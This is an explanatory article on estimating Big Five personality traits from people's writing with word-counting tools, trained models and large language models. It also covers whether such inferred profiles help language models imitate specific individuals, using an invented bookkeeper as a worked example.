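# Inferring personality from writing, and whether inferred profiles help language models imitate individuals

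## What are trait inference and persona fidelity?

Trait inference means estimating a person's psychological traits, such as extraversion or conscientiousness, from something other than a questionnaire, usually from their social media posts, emails or essays. Persona fidelity is how closely a language model's answers, choices or writing match those of the particular person it imitates. A recent practice involves both. Software estimates a trait profile from someone's writing, a developer puts the profile into a language model's instructions, and the model then responds in the person's place. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, see a use for such stand-ins in research, where recruiting large groups for every study costs time and money. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, imagine an assistant that answers email as its owner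 would.

### Traits and questionnaires

A trait is a lasting tendency in how a person thinks, feels and behaves, and people have it to different degrees. *Personality Traits*, a Noba textbook module, counts talkativeness as a trait because people who talk a lot at home tend to talk a lot at work and to still do so ten years later, while other people talk less. Speaking is not a trait, because almost everybody does it. "Introvert" and "extravert" name the two ends of a range, and most people score near the middle, as they do on any trait scale.

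The most widely used trait model is the Big Five. Its five scores are largely independent, so how extraverted someone is only weakly predicts how anxious or tidy they are. The everyday examples below are based on Noba's.

| Trait | A high scorer, for example | A low scorer, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | enjoys seeing new kinds of haircut | keeps to a few narrow interests |
| Conscientiousness | is never late for a date | acts on the spur of the moment |
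| Extraversion | is the life of the party | would rather spend the evening reading |
| Agreeableness | forgives easily | is quick to assert their own rights |
| Neuroticism | worries constantly about little things | stays calm through small annoyances |

Psychologists usually measure these traits by asking people about themselves. Soto and John's *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* introduced a questionnaire of 60 short statements, twelve for each trait. It uses the names "Negative Emotionality" for neuroticism and "Open-Mindedness" for openness. The respondent rates each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Half the statements describe the low end of a trait, and the scorer subtracts the answers to those from 6.

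Ruth, an invented bookkeeper, gives a 2 to being outgoing and sociable, which counts as 2, and a 5 to being quiet, which is reversed to 1. If her twelve extraversion answers add up to 32 after the reversals, dividing by twelve gives a score of 2.67. The average in Soto and John's internet sample of 1,000 adults was 3.23, and if scores follow a bell curve, about three quarters of such a group would score higher than Ruth. Some questionnaires skip the division. The scoring rule for the IPIP, a public pool of personality items, is to reverse the relevant answers and add everything up, which would give Ruth 32. The reversals also offset the tendency of some people to agree with everything, so someone who answers 5 to every item scores exactly 3.

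A score like 2.67 is self-reported, and self-reports are the usual standard for judging what software infers. The score already leaves out a lot of detail. Soto and John divide each trait into three narrower ones, called facets. For extraversion, these are sociability, assertiveness and energy level. Ruth might score 1.75 on sociability, 2.50 on assertiveness and 3.75 on energy. A sociable person with little energy could also score 2.67 overall.

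### Why personality might show in words

Personality researchers look to language because of the lexical hypothesis, the idea that every important personality characteristic should be reflected in the words people use to describe one another. In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched a dictionary for such words and compiled an initial list of almost 18,000. Later researchers derived the Big Five using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together words that tend to be true of the same people. Strictly, the hypothesis concerns the vocabulary for describing other people, not how a person with a given trait writes. Trait inference depends on a looser reading, used by Di Cursi and colleagues, in which stable differences between people leave measurable traces in everyday language. The strict reading does not imply the looser one, because English can have the word "punctual"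 even if punctual people write just like everyone else. Finding out whether they do requires experiments.

### Correlation, error, reliability and validity

Two numbers recur in those experiments. Correlation, written *r*, expresses how well two sets of scores put people in the same order and at the same relative distances. To compute it, a researcher converts each score into its distance from the average, in units of the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), multiplies each person's two converted scores together, and averages the products. The result runs from −1 through 0, no linear relation, to 1, a perfect one. Mean absolute error, or MAE, is the average distance between predicted and true scores:

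MAE = (sum of |predicted − true| over all people) ÷ (number of people)

If a program puts Ruth's extraversion at 3.10, it has missed by 0.43.

Correlation and mean absolute error (MAE) can disagree badly. If a program adds exactly one point to everybody's true score, its estimates correlate perfectly with the true scores but have an MAE of 1. A program that assigns everybody the average score has a fairly low MAE, even though it doesn't distinguish one person from another. Di Cursi and colleagues therefore warn that low average error is not, by itself, evidence that a model has captured an individual.

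Correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 are often called small, medium and large. These labels come from the statistician Jacob Cohen, who admitted that the choice was arbitrary, according to *Recalibrating expectations about effect size*. Squaring the correlation is more informative because it gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. *Meaningful Associations Redux* gives the example of a correlation of 0.5, which accounts for 25%. The table below also shows what each correlation means for guessing one person's extraversion. It assumes bell-shaped scores, the standard deviation of 0.80 that Soto and John found in their internet sample, and a guesser who makes the best possible use of the information.

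| Correlation | Variation accounted for | Chance of telling which of two people scores higher | Average miss on the 1-to-5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 80% | 0.38 |

At a correlation of 0.1, a tool that guesses which of two people scores higher on a trait does little better than a coin toss. At 0.3 it does only slightly better than that, and at 0.5 it still puts one pair in three in the wrong order. If a tool with a correlation of 0.3 places Ruth one standard deviation below average, the best estimate of her score is 2.99, and the 95% range for her true score runs from about 1.5 to 4.5, which is most of the scale.

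Such correlations still have value. Weinerová, Szűcs and Ioannidis (2022), in *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology*, collected 12,412 correlations by hand from journals and found a median of 0.17, with three quarters at or below 0.33. A correlation of 0.3 is a good result for a psychologist who studies thousands of people, but it is a weak basis for a statement about one person, such as Ruth.

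Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. One way to check it is to give the same people the same questionnaire twice. When 110 students retook Soto and John's questionnaire after eight weeks, the correlation between their two sets of scores averaged 0.80 across the five traits. Since people's self-report scores vary from one occasion to the next, an inferred score should not be expected to match them perfectly. Another check is a statistic called alpha, which is higher when people's answers to the statements on one scale correlate more strongly. Alpha was at least 0.83 for every trait.

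Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. The number of letters in a surname is perfectly reliable but has no validity as a measure of extraversion. Part of the evidence for a questionnaire's validity is whether people's descriptions of themselves agree with other people's descriptions of them. Soto and John had 184 students described by someone who knew them, mostly a friend or romantic partner. These descriptions correlated with the students' self-descriptions at 0.56 on average, ranging from 0.42 for openness to 0.69 for extraversion. Those figures are a rough standard for software, which has only the person's text to work from.

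### Language models, persona prompts and digital twins

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. It assigns a probability to every fragment of a word that could follow the text it is given. The software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Instructions work because everything already in the text affects the probabilities.

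A persona prompt is text that tells the model which person or kind of person to answer as. It can be one line about a middle-aged bookkeeper who keeps to herself, but it can also be very long. Wellyanto and colleagues describe earlier systems that gave the model two hours of interview transcripts or the raw text of a 500-question survey.

When the material concerns one real individual, the result is called a digital twin, a term borrowed from engineering. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a twin's task as answering new questions as that individual would, so a system that only repeats what Ruth has already said does not qualify. The paper adds that every twin is a lossy representation, since no set of inputs captures a whole person.

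Fidelity to a person also has more than one component. *TwinVoice* (2025) separates a person's mindset from their linguistic expression, roughly what they think and how they put it. A twin could vote exactly as Ruth would and sound nothing like her. Wellyanto and colleagues asked people how they told an acquaintance from an impostor in a text chat, and the answers included writing style and biographical facts as well as personality. Of these, a trait profile directly describes only personality.

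### Matching a population and matching a person

Much of the early enthusiasm for simulated respondents came from their success at matching populations rather than individuals. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) recounts that researchers gave models the social and demographic backgrounds of real people and reproduced the spread of opinion in many subgroups. The researchers called this property algorithmic fidelity. Nobody had checked whether each simulated answer matched that of the person whose background the model was given.

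A model can get better at matching a group's overall opinion while getting worse at predicting its individual members, or the reverse. Suppose that 60 of the 100 members of Ruth's allotment society would come to a summer party. A model that answers yes for 60 members chosen at random matches the overall split exactly, but on average it is right about only 52 members. A model that answers yes for everybody is right about 60 members, but it wrongly predicts that all 100 would come.

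Real twins show the same gap. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with rich personal data reached an accuracy of 0.748 on individual answers, compared with 0.746 for twins with only demographic information and 0.629 for random answers. *Mind the Gaps* reports a correlation of only about 0.20 between twins and their humans on new material. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) found overall accuracy between 67.8% and 72.0% across 17 tasks, but correlations were mostly below 0.30 when they compared people on one question at a time. Correlations were much higher when they compared answers across questions for one person at a time. That second kind of agreement is easier to get, because some questions draw higher answers from nearly everyone, and a model can learn this without knowing anything about Ruth. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce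 Human Measurement?* (2026) similarly concludes from research on response distributions that matching a population's summary figures does not guarantee a match in how individuals vary.

### From writing to imitation

Imitating someone from an inferred profile takes four steps: collecting their writing, inferring a profile, writing a prompt and generating the behaviour. Any step can fail even if the others work. In Ruth's case, a developer collects her posts from the allotment society's online forum. Software, either a word-counting program such as LIWC or a language model, turns the posts into five trait scores. The developer puts these into a persona prompt, which may present them as numbers or as a description. The model then answers on Ruth's behalf whether she would volunteer to run the society's open day. The imitation succeeds if the answer matches what Ruth herself would do.

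The writing may be unrepresentative. The forum is friendly and Ruth is chattier there than anywhere else, so even flawless software would describe her as more talkative than her colleagues know her to be.

The posts may instead be typical of her, and the inference wrong. In that case, the software treats her excitement about compost as sociability and puts her extraversion at 3.90, 1.23 above her self-report score.

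Suppose instead that the software gets 2.67 exactly right. The developer may still write "Ruth is an introvert", which turns a mild tendency into a type and omits her high energy. Zhang and Ma point out that telling a model that someone is 65 may also introduce associations the developer didn't specify, such as retirement, poor health or a certain income. The word "introvert" could do the same.

Even with a fair prompt, the model may fail to use the profile well, either by barely changing its answers or by turning Ruth into a caricature of shyness. Di Cursi and colleagues tested this step alone by giving four models people's true Big Five scores, with no writing, and having them fill in the questionnaire. Of the four, GPT-4 most clearly turned the scores into consistent answers. All four models are now old, and the other three were small open ones, so the result is better evidence that this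 step can fail than that it still fails in current models.

Finally, even if every earlier step works, the imitation may still be wrong, because traits don't determine much of a person's behaviour. The psychologist Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that people are much less consistent across situations than trait theory suggests. For example, a child who cheats on tests may strictly follow the rules of a game. Mischel's more radical suggestion, that broad traits might be an illusion, is hard to reconcile with the agreement between students and their friends. But traits correlate only modestly with particular acts. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* describes an analysis of 200 everyday behaviours by Elleman and colleagues. Even for the ten behaviours most closely tied to each trait, the average correlation ranged from only 0.18 for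 emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism) to 0.36 for extraversion. So even if a model correctly infers that Ruth is quiet, she may still run the open day because an old friend started it.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the chain worked, either. An inflated extraversion score can cancel out a model's tendency to portray everyone as timid. And if most members of the society would volunteer, a model that has never seen Ruth's writing will usually be right about her. Any test of an imitation therefore needs a no-person baseline, which is the score that a prediction gets without information about the individual.

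## How do word-counting and trained tools turn text into trait scores?

Software that estimates traits from writing first turns the text into numbers, such as the share of words that express anger. A statistical model then turns those numbers into trait scores. Older tools count words from lists that psychologists drew up, while newer ones learn from large collections of writing which words and patterns matter.

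### Counting words with LIWC

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC, is the best-known word-counting program in psychology. Its current version, LIWC-22, contains more than 100 dictionaries, each a list of words, word stems and emoticons for one category. LIWC's *How It Works* describes a list for "affiliation", the need to connect with others, which has over 350 entries, including "community" and "together". A word can be on several lists, so "celebrate" counts as both positive emotion and achievement, and every anger word also counts as a negative emotion word.

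The program takes each word of a text in turn, looks it up in every list, and adds one to the count of each category where it finds a match. It then converts the counts to percentages:

category score = 100 × (words that match the category) ÷ (all words in the text)

Suppose that Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, posts this on her allotment society's forum:

> I am mad about my compost heap. The smell is awful, but the worms are happy and so am I. We celebrate the first harvest together on Sunday. My friend Joan is not coming, because she hates the rain. Bring cake and a chair, and I will bring the tea.

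The post has 50 words, so each match adds two percentage points. The table uses simplified word lists.

| Category | Matching words | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person singular | I (three times), my (twice) | 5 | 10% |
| Articles | the (five times), a | 6 | 12% |
| Affiliation | we, together, friend | 3 | 6% |
| Positive emotion | happy, celebrate | 2 | 4% |
| Negative emotion | mad, awful, hates | 3 | 6% |
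| Anger | mad, hates | 2 | 4% |
| Achievement | celebrate | 1 | 2% |

The post scores as more negative than positive, although Ruth is plainly enjoying herself. "Mad" expresses delight here, "awful" describes a smell, and Joan is the one who hates the rain.

LIWC's developers call the program "a relatively crude instrument" and give the word "mad" as an example of a counting error. They argue that such errors matter less in longer texts, because a happy writer will usually use several happy words and few angry ones. They consider 10,000 words far more reliable than 100 and advise some scepticism about any text with fewer than 25 to 50. But more text doesn't solve every problem. If Ruth often writes about her gloomy friend Joan, the program will keep adding Joan's feelings to Ruth's score. Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective*, note a tension between reliability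 and validity in automated text analysis. A program counts the same text the same way every time, but critics argue that it misses nuances a human analyst would catch.

LIWC also calculates four summary variables, which it reports as percentiles from 1 to 99:

- **Analytical Thinking** combines several categories of function words, which are words such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. High scores go with formal, logical writing, and low scores with more personal and intuitive writing.
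- **Clout** reflects the social status, confidence or leadership that a writer displays.
- **Authenticity** originally came from experiments in which people lied or told the truth. The developers now think it has more to do with how little people monitor what they say. Prepared speeches score low and chats between close friends score high.
- **Emotional Tone** merges positive and negative tone, and a score below 50 suggests a more negative text.

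The exact algorithms are proprietary, but the developers refer users to the research articles behind them. The program may leave a summary variable blank if the text is very short.

### From percentages to a trait

None of these numbers is a Big Five score. Clout may sound like extraversion, but it summarises the style of a text and does not estimate how its author would fill in a questionnaire. For that, a researcher needs a second model, built from the data of people who have both supplied some writing and answered a questionnaire. A common choice is linear regression:

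predicted trait = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each *x* is a category score, each *b* is the weight for that category, and b₀ is a starting value. Suppose that a model for extraversion starts at 3.20, adds 0.05 for each percentage point of affiliation and of positive emotion, and subtracts 0.05 for each percentage point of articles. These weights are invented, but they give Ruth's post a score as follows:

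3.20 + (0.05 × 6) + (0.05 × 4) − (0.05 × 12) = 3.10

The model thus makes her out to be more extraverted than her self-report score of 2.67.

Ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the squared errors, added up over everyone in the training group, as small as possible. With thousands of possible words, that is risky. If the three most extraverted people in the group all happen to keep greyhounds, "greyhound" may get a large weight. Ridge regression reduces this risk by penalising large weights. It minimises

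Σ(true score − predicted score)² + λ(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₖ²)

where a larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. The researcher must then test the model on people whose data played no part in the training. Not everyone has done so. Marengo and Montag (2020), in *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining*, pooled 23 studies, and several of them had reported accuracy on the same people who had supplied the training data.

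### Letting the data choose the words

A fixed dictionary can only measure the categories its makers chose. LIWC, for example, has no category for parties, though talk of parties is one of the clearer signs of extraversion. In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) drew the words they studied from the texts themselves, which they called an open-vocabulary approach. They analysed 15.4 million Facebook status updates from about 75,000 volunteers, who had written an average of 4,129 words each and had also taken personality questionnaires.

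The researchers extracted two kinds of features from the updates. One was a set of 24,530 words and short phrases, each used by at least 1% of the volunteers. They kept a phrase only if its words appeared together much more often than chance would produce. The other was a set of 2,000 topics from an algorithm called Latent Dirichlet Allocation, which groups words that tend to occur in the same messages. Nobody told it what the groups should be. One topic consisted of the days of the week. A person's score on a topic adds up, over all the words they used, how often they used each word multiplied by the probability that the word belongs to the topic:

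topic score = Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | person)

Schwartz and colleagues then tested every feature separately for a link with each trait, adjusting for age and gender. Extraverts wrote "party" and "love you" more often, while introverts wrote more about computers, reading and Japanese cartoons. People high in neuroticism used the phrase "sick of", which is more informative than "sick" alone, which could refer to the flu. Emotionally stable people mentioned sports, holidays and church.

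The researchers fitted ridge regressions to data from three quarters of the volunteers and tested how well these features predicted the traits of the rest. Predictions from words, phrases and topics together had correlations of 0.31 to 0.42 with self-report scores. Predictions from LIWC categories alone had correlations of 0.21 to 0.29, and adding those categories to the words, phrases and topics did not improve the predictions.

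Models using the same open-vocabulary features predicted gender correctly 91.9% of the time, and their age predictions correlated with actual age at 0.84. Facebook writing revealed much more about a person's age and gender than about their personality. Unlike the tests of individual words, the predictive models did not adjust for age or gender, so they may have predicted traits partly from language associated with age and gender.

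The method also needs many people. When Schwartz and colleagues looked for words and phrases associated with gender in random samples of their volunteers, they found none among 50 people, 7 among 500 and 1,489 among 5,000. They recommend ready-made word lists for small samples or for testing a specific theory.

### From words to vectors

Counting individual words treats "compost" and "manure" as unrelated. Word embeddings fix this by representing each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. A program learns the vectors from a large amount of ordinary text, without any personality scores.

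Arnoux, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *25 Tweets to Know You*, applied the idea to 1,323 Twitter users who had completed a 50-item questionnaire. They averaged the vectors of all the words in each user's tweets, which produced 200 numbers per user. They fed these to a Gaussian process, a flexible form of regression that draws on the scores of people with similar vectors. The vectors covered 92% of the words people used, compared with 62% for LIWC. The correlation with self-report scores averaged 0.33 across the five traits. With only 25 tweets per user, the method did about as well as the best earlier method with 200 tweets.

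The table compares these results with those of the Facebook study. The two studies used different people and different amounts of text, so methods can be compared fairly only within the same study.

| Trait | LIWC, Schwartz and colleagues | Words, phrases and topics, Schwartz and colleagues | LIWC, Arnoux and colleagues | Word vectors, Arnoux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
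| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Averaging word vectors discards word order, so "Joan hates Ruth" and "Ruth hates Joan" get the same vector. Encoders, which are neural networks, avoid this problem. They give each word a vector that depends on the words around it, so "mad" gets different vectors in "mad about my compost heap" and "mad at the council". The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. They trained it by hiding words in ordinary text and having it predict them from the words on either side.

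A developer can adapt an encoder to traits by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a new task. The developer adds a final layer that takes a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers, much like the regression formula above, and trains the model on texts whose authors have known trait scores. After each batch of texts, the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights in both the new layer and the encoder to reduce the error in its predictions, so the way the encoder turns text into numbers adapts to the trait. Standard BERT can take only 512 word fragments at a time, so the developer must cut longer writing into pieces and combine the results. A developer can also combine an encoder's output with word-category scores, as in *Predicting personality with psycholinguistic and language model features*.

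Fine-tuned encoders are hard to inspect. Anyone can look up the weight for anger words in a regression on LIWC categories, but BERT has over a hundred million weights, none of them labeled. A model trained on students' posts might learn to associate worrying about exams with neuroticism, and then misjudge people who have left school. Researchers interviewed in PsyPost's *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds* complained that most studies had looked only at performance, not at whether models were "just picking up on superficial patterns and biases in the data". Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025), in *Text speaks louder*, addressed this with explainability techniques, which estimate how much each word contributed to a model's prediction.

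### Commercial services

The most prominent commercial tool was IBM's Watson Personality Insights, which took a person's text and returned Big Five scores. It supported English, Spanish, Japanese, Arabic and Korean. Arnoux and colleagues at IBM wrote that their method, trained on the Twitter users described above, was available through the company's cloud platform.

IBM put the service's mean absolute error at about 0.09 to 0.12, depending on the language, on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives little evidence that the service could tell people apart. In the sample that Arnoux and colleagues used, the standard deviation of scores averaged about 0.15 across the five traits. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who ignored the tweets and guessed the mean for everybody would be off by about 0.12 on average. Even a well-calibrated tool with a correlation of 0.33 would reduce that error by only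 about 6%.

The service no longer exists. According to IBM's developer documentation, *Class PersonalityInsightsV3*, the company stopped accepting new users on 1 December 2020 and set 1 December 2021 as the date for deleting existing installations. It offered no direct replacement, but suggested a different product that extracts keywords, sentiment and emotion. When Jones (2020) asked about the decision in *Watson PI Deprecated*, a thread on IBM's community forum, Sean Sodha replied for the company that IBM was retiring the service because it had been "frozen" for several years.

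Other options remain in 2026. LIWC-22 is available as a desktop program, but users have to supply the second model themselves. Receptiviti, a Canadian company co-founded by LIWC's creator James Pennebaker, sells businesses LIWC-based analysis that includes ready-made Big Five scores. Humantic AI's *IBM Watson alternative* advertises Big Five scores from a piece of text, a LinkedIn profile or an email address. Its promise of the highest accuracy in its category is a marketing claim. Developers with labelled text can download BERT for free and fine-tune it, and those without any can ask a general-purpose language model to rate the author.

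### How strongly language and traits are related

*The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) is a meta-analysis of LIWC and the Big Five, covering 31 samples and 85,724 people. It examined 52 word categories. Even the category most strongly linked to each trait's self-report scores correlated with them at only 0.08 to 0.14, ignoring the sign. According to the supplement, people who used more anger words were less agreeable (−0.14), and those who used more negative emotion words were less conscientious and less emotionally stable (−0.12 for each). Long words correlated with openness (0.11), and social words with extraversion (0.08). These figures are slightly higher than the raw correlations because the researchers corrected for the unreliability of the questionnaires.

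Extraverts also talked more, but they hardly wrote more. The correlation between extraversion and word count was about 0.23 in speech and 0.03 in writing. A tool that learned its rules from conversation could therefore score emails inaccurately.

Moreno, Martínez-Huertas and colleagues (2021) pooled 23 estimates in *Can personality traits be measured analyzing written language?* and found higher correlations, from 0.26 for agreeableness and neuroticism to 0.30 for openness. The two results are compatible because many of the studies they included combined a large number of cues into one prediction.

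Combining weak cues helps as long as they don't all carry the same information. If *k* cues each correlate with a trait at *r*, and each pair of cues correlates at *c*, the best combination of them has a correlation *R* with the trait, where

R² = k × r² ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Ten unrelated cues that each correlate at 0.10 with a trait together correlate with it at 0.32. If the cues also correlate with one another at 0.20, their combined correlation with the trait is only 0.19. Word categories overlap, since someone who swears a lot will usually score high on anger as well. In the meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues, all the LIWC categories together accounted for an average of 5.1% of the variation in self-reported traits, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23. This is close to what the LIWC models achieved on Facebook.

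Cues can also contradict each other. When Koutsoumpis and colleagues ran LIWC on their own paper for fun, its many articles ("the" and "a") suggested low extraversion, but its social and emotional words suggested high extraversion. A trained model combines conflicting cues by giving each one a weight.

Training seems to make these tools substantially more accurate. Moreno and colleagues found correlations between 0.42 and 0.58 when a study had used a trained prediction model, and between 0.21 and 0.25 when it had not. The higher range is probably too optimistic, because it comes from only four estimates per trait, and one study of 376 people reported correlations of 0.58 to 0.78, far above any other in the collection. Conference papers also reported higher correlations than journal articles. *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014)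 is a better guide. It describes a model built from the writing of 66,732 Facebook users, which reached correlations from 0.35 to 0.43 on 4,824 people whose data had not been used to build it.

Much of this evidence comes from the Facebook volunteers, who took their questionnaires through an app called myPersonality, whose owners have since stopped sharing the data. These volunteers make up most of the people in the meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues. Of the 23 studies that Marengo and Montag pooled, 17 used myPersonality data, and at least six of those 17 also appear among the supposedly independent estimates of Moreno and colleagues. The meta-analyses agree partly because they contain the same people. These people were mostly young, with an average age of 23 in the sample of Schwartz and colleagues, and they were writing on Facebook between 2009 and 2011.

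Researchers disagree about what correlations of this size are good for. Moreno and colleagues call their correlations promising and point out that different questionnaires for the same trait often correlate with each other at less than 0.50. Marengo and Montag found an average correlation of 0.34 for predictions from Facebook data, which included likes and pictures as well as text. They concluded that such predictions may be useful for describing groups but not for assessing individuals. Their conclusion about individuals is the relevant one for imitating a particular person.

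### Cues that are valid and cues that readers use

People also judge a writer's personality from some of the same words. The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, is a way to check whether they are right to do so. A reader can't observe Ruth's conscientiousness directly, only cues such as her swearing. A cue's validity is its correlation with the trait, and its utilization is its correlation with the reader's judgement; either can be high when the other is zero.

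Koutsoumpis and colleagues compared the two, measuring the trait with self-reports and the judgement with observers' ratings. The table gives some results from their supplement.

| Cue | Trait | Correlation with self-report (validity) | Correlation with observers' ratings (utilization) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | Conscientiousness | −0.11 | −0.35 |
| Anger words | Agreeableness | −0.14 | −0.35 |
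| "I", "me" and "my" | Emotional stability | −0.10 | −0.29 |
| Words of more than six letters | Openness | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Tentative words, such as "maybe" | Openness | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Family words | Openness | −0.08 | 0.06 |

Observers were right that people who swear are less conscientious, but they greatly overestimated the strength of the link. They took tentative language as a sign of openness, which it was not, and what they inferred from family words was the reverse of the actual relationship. Only 20 of the 260 pairings of a word category with a trait correlated with both the self-reports and the observers' ratings, and these are the "kernel of truth" in the paper's title.

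Together, the word categories accounted for 38.5% of the variation in observers' ratings, compared with 5.1% for self-reports. The larger figure is uncertain because it comes from only five studies. For example, the correlation between swearing and observers' ratings of conscientiousness had a 95% confidence interval from −0.59 to −0.10. Self-reports aren't perfect, and observers may notice things that people won't admit about themselves. But in the two studies for which the figure was available, observers' ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.05 to 0.16 on average, far below the 0.56 that Soto and John found for friends and partners.

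The choice of training data therefore affects what a tool's accuracy means. A model trained on observers' ratings should score much better than one trained on self-reports, because readers' impressions depend heavily on the same words the model is given. Such a model predicts how Ruth comes across to readers, and it would penalize her swearing about three times as much as her own answers justify.

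## How well do large language models read personality from text?

A large language model can estimate a writer's traits zero-shot, meaning from instructions alone, with no scored texts to learn from. This avoids the main difficulty of building the older tools, which required thousands of people to supply both writing and questionnaire answers. But accuracy varies widely. In some studies the model's scores agree with self-reports about as well as an acquaintance's description might, and in others they are barely better than chance.

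### Three ways to get a score

The simplest method is to give the model the text, the names of the five traits and a scale, and ask for a score on each trait. *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* uses a typical prompt, which tells GPT-4 to act as a social psychologist and score each trait from −0.5 (does not apply to the author) to +0.5 (applies). Some prompts also define the traits or ask the model to write out its reasoning before scoring (chain-of-thought prompting).

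Alternatively, the model can fill in a questionnaire. With Ruth's forum posts in the prompt, it rates each statement, such as "is outgoing, sociable", from 1 to 5. Ordinary code then scores the answers as it would for a human respondent, reversing them where needed and averaging them. The model can rate Ruth as an observer or answer as if it were Ruth, and answering as Ruth is already a small act of imitation. Zhu and Coifman (2025) reported that GPT-4o was more accurate when it produced item scores before trait scores. The gain may matter little, because *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) reviews what appears to be the same study, of 102 interviews, and describes its correlations as mostly null or negative, apart from 0.25 for agreeableness.

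Developers can also fine-tune a large language model, as they do an encoder such as BERT, but that requires scored texts again. A large model has billions of weights and a study may have only a few hundred people, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each original table of weights, W, unchanged and trains only a small correction:

W′ = W + s × B × A

Here *s* is a fixed scaling number, and B and A are two narrow tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. An option that takes even less computation is to leave the model unchanged, use it to turn each whole text into one vector, and fit a ridge regression to the vectors.

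### Diaries and streams of thought

The most favourable zero-shot results come from Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. One group of people said aloud whatever came to mind, and another recorded short daily video diaries. Seven commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, then scored everyone on the Big Five. The University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* reports that the two groups totalled just over 160 people and that the researchers had the models answer personality questions the way each person would.

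*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the diary group, describes the material in more detail. The 108 participants spent about a minute a day describing the most significant event of their day: what happened, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. On average, each person produced 15 diaries of 120 words, or about 1,800 words in total. If the personality study used all 108 people, just over 50 others supplied streams of thought. In a group that small, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.61.

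Wright and colleagues found that the models' scores agreed with self-reports as well as or better than several established benchmarks, including other people's ratings and purpose-built machine learning models. Zhu and colleagues call this agreement moderate, by which they mean correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. The University of Michigan release says the models often beat friends and family, but also that the study did not test friends or family. The models were compared with correlations from other studies of other people, so the result depends heavily on which studies are chosen. In Soto and John's sample, ratings by friends and partners correlated with self-reports at 0.56, above the moderate range.

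The seven models differed in accuracy, and the average of their scores agreed with self-reports better than any single model's scores did. The formula for combining word categories also applies to averaging models, with *k* models in place of *k* cues.

*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) reports figures that can be used to check this. GPT-4o's and Gemini 1.5 Pro's extraversion ratings, based on a year of people's Facebook posts, each correlated with self-reports at 0.18 and with each other at 0.77. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.19 between their average and self-reports, which matches the paper's result. If seven models each correlated with self-reports at 0.35 and with one another at 0.70, their average would reach 0.41, and adding more such models could not raise it above 0.42. Averaging reduces errors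 specific to one model, but not errors that all the models share, such as mistaking enthusiasm about a hobby for sociability.

Besides questionnaire results, the scores in Wright and colleagues' study predicted people's day-to-day emotions, stress and social behaviour, and whether they had received a mental health diagnosis or sought treatment. Two features of the diary group probably helped. Speakers who say in a diary who was there and how they felt are partly reporting the emotions and social behaviour that the model is supposed to predict. The recruiters had also balanced the group between people with and without a history of mental health treatment, which makes differences in mental health larger and easier to detect than in the general population.

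In the follow-up, the models' measured accuracy depended heavily on what their scores were compared with. Ringwald and colleagues had six models score the diaries for five kinds of psychological problem, such as detachment and disinhibition, rather than the Big Five. The averaged scores correlated at 0.42 with what people reported about themselves on the same days, but at only 0.28 with a questionnaire on the same problems that people had filled in before the diaries began. A profile meant for imitating someone next year needs to capture characteristics that last beyond the weeks a diary describes.

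### Writing that sets out to reveal the writer

Diaries and streams of thought are elicited text, produced because a researcher asked people to talk about themselves. Most of what a developer could collect from Ruth is incidental text, which she wrote for other reasons, such as to sell a lawnmower or complain about the rain.

In a 2024 experiment summarised by Di Cursi and colleagues, Peters and others recruited 600 Americans to chat with GPT-4, which then estimated their personality traits. When the chatbot's role was to assess the user's personality, its estimates correlated with self-reports at about 0.44 on average. The estimates were least accurate when it acted as a neutral assistant, although companies store logs of this kind of conversation in bulk.

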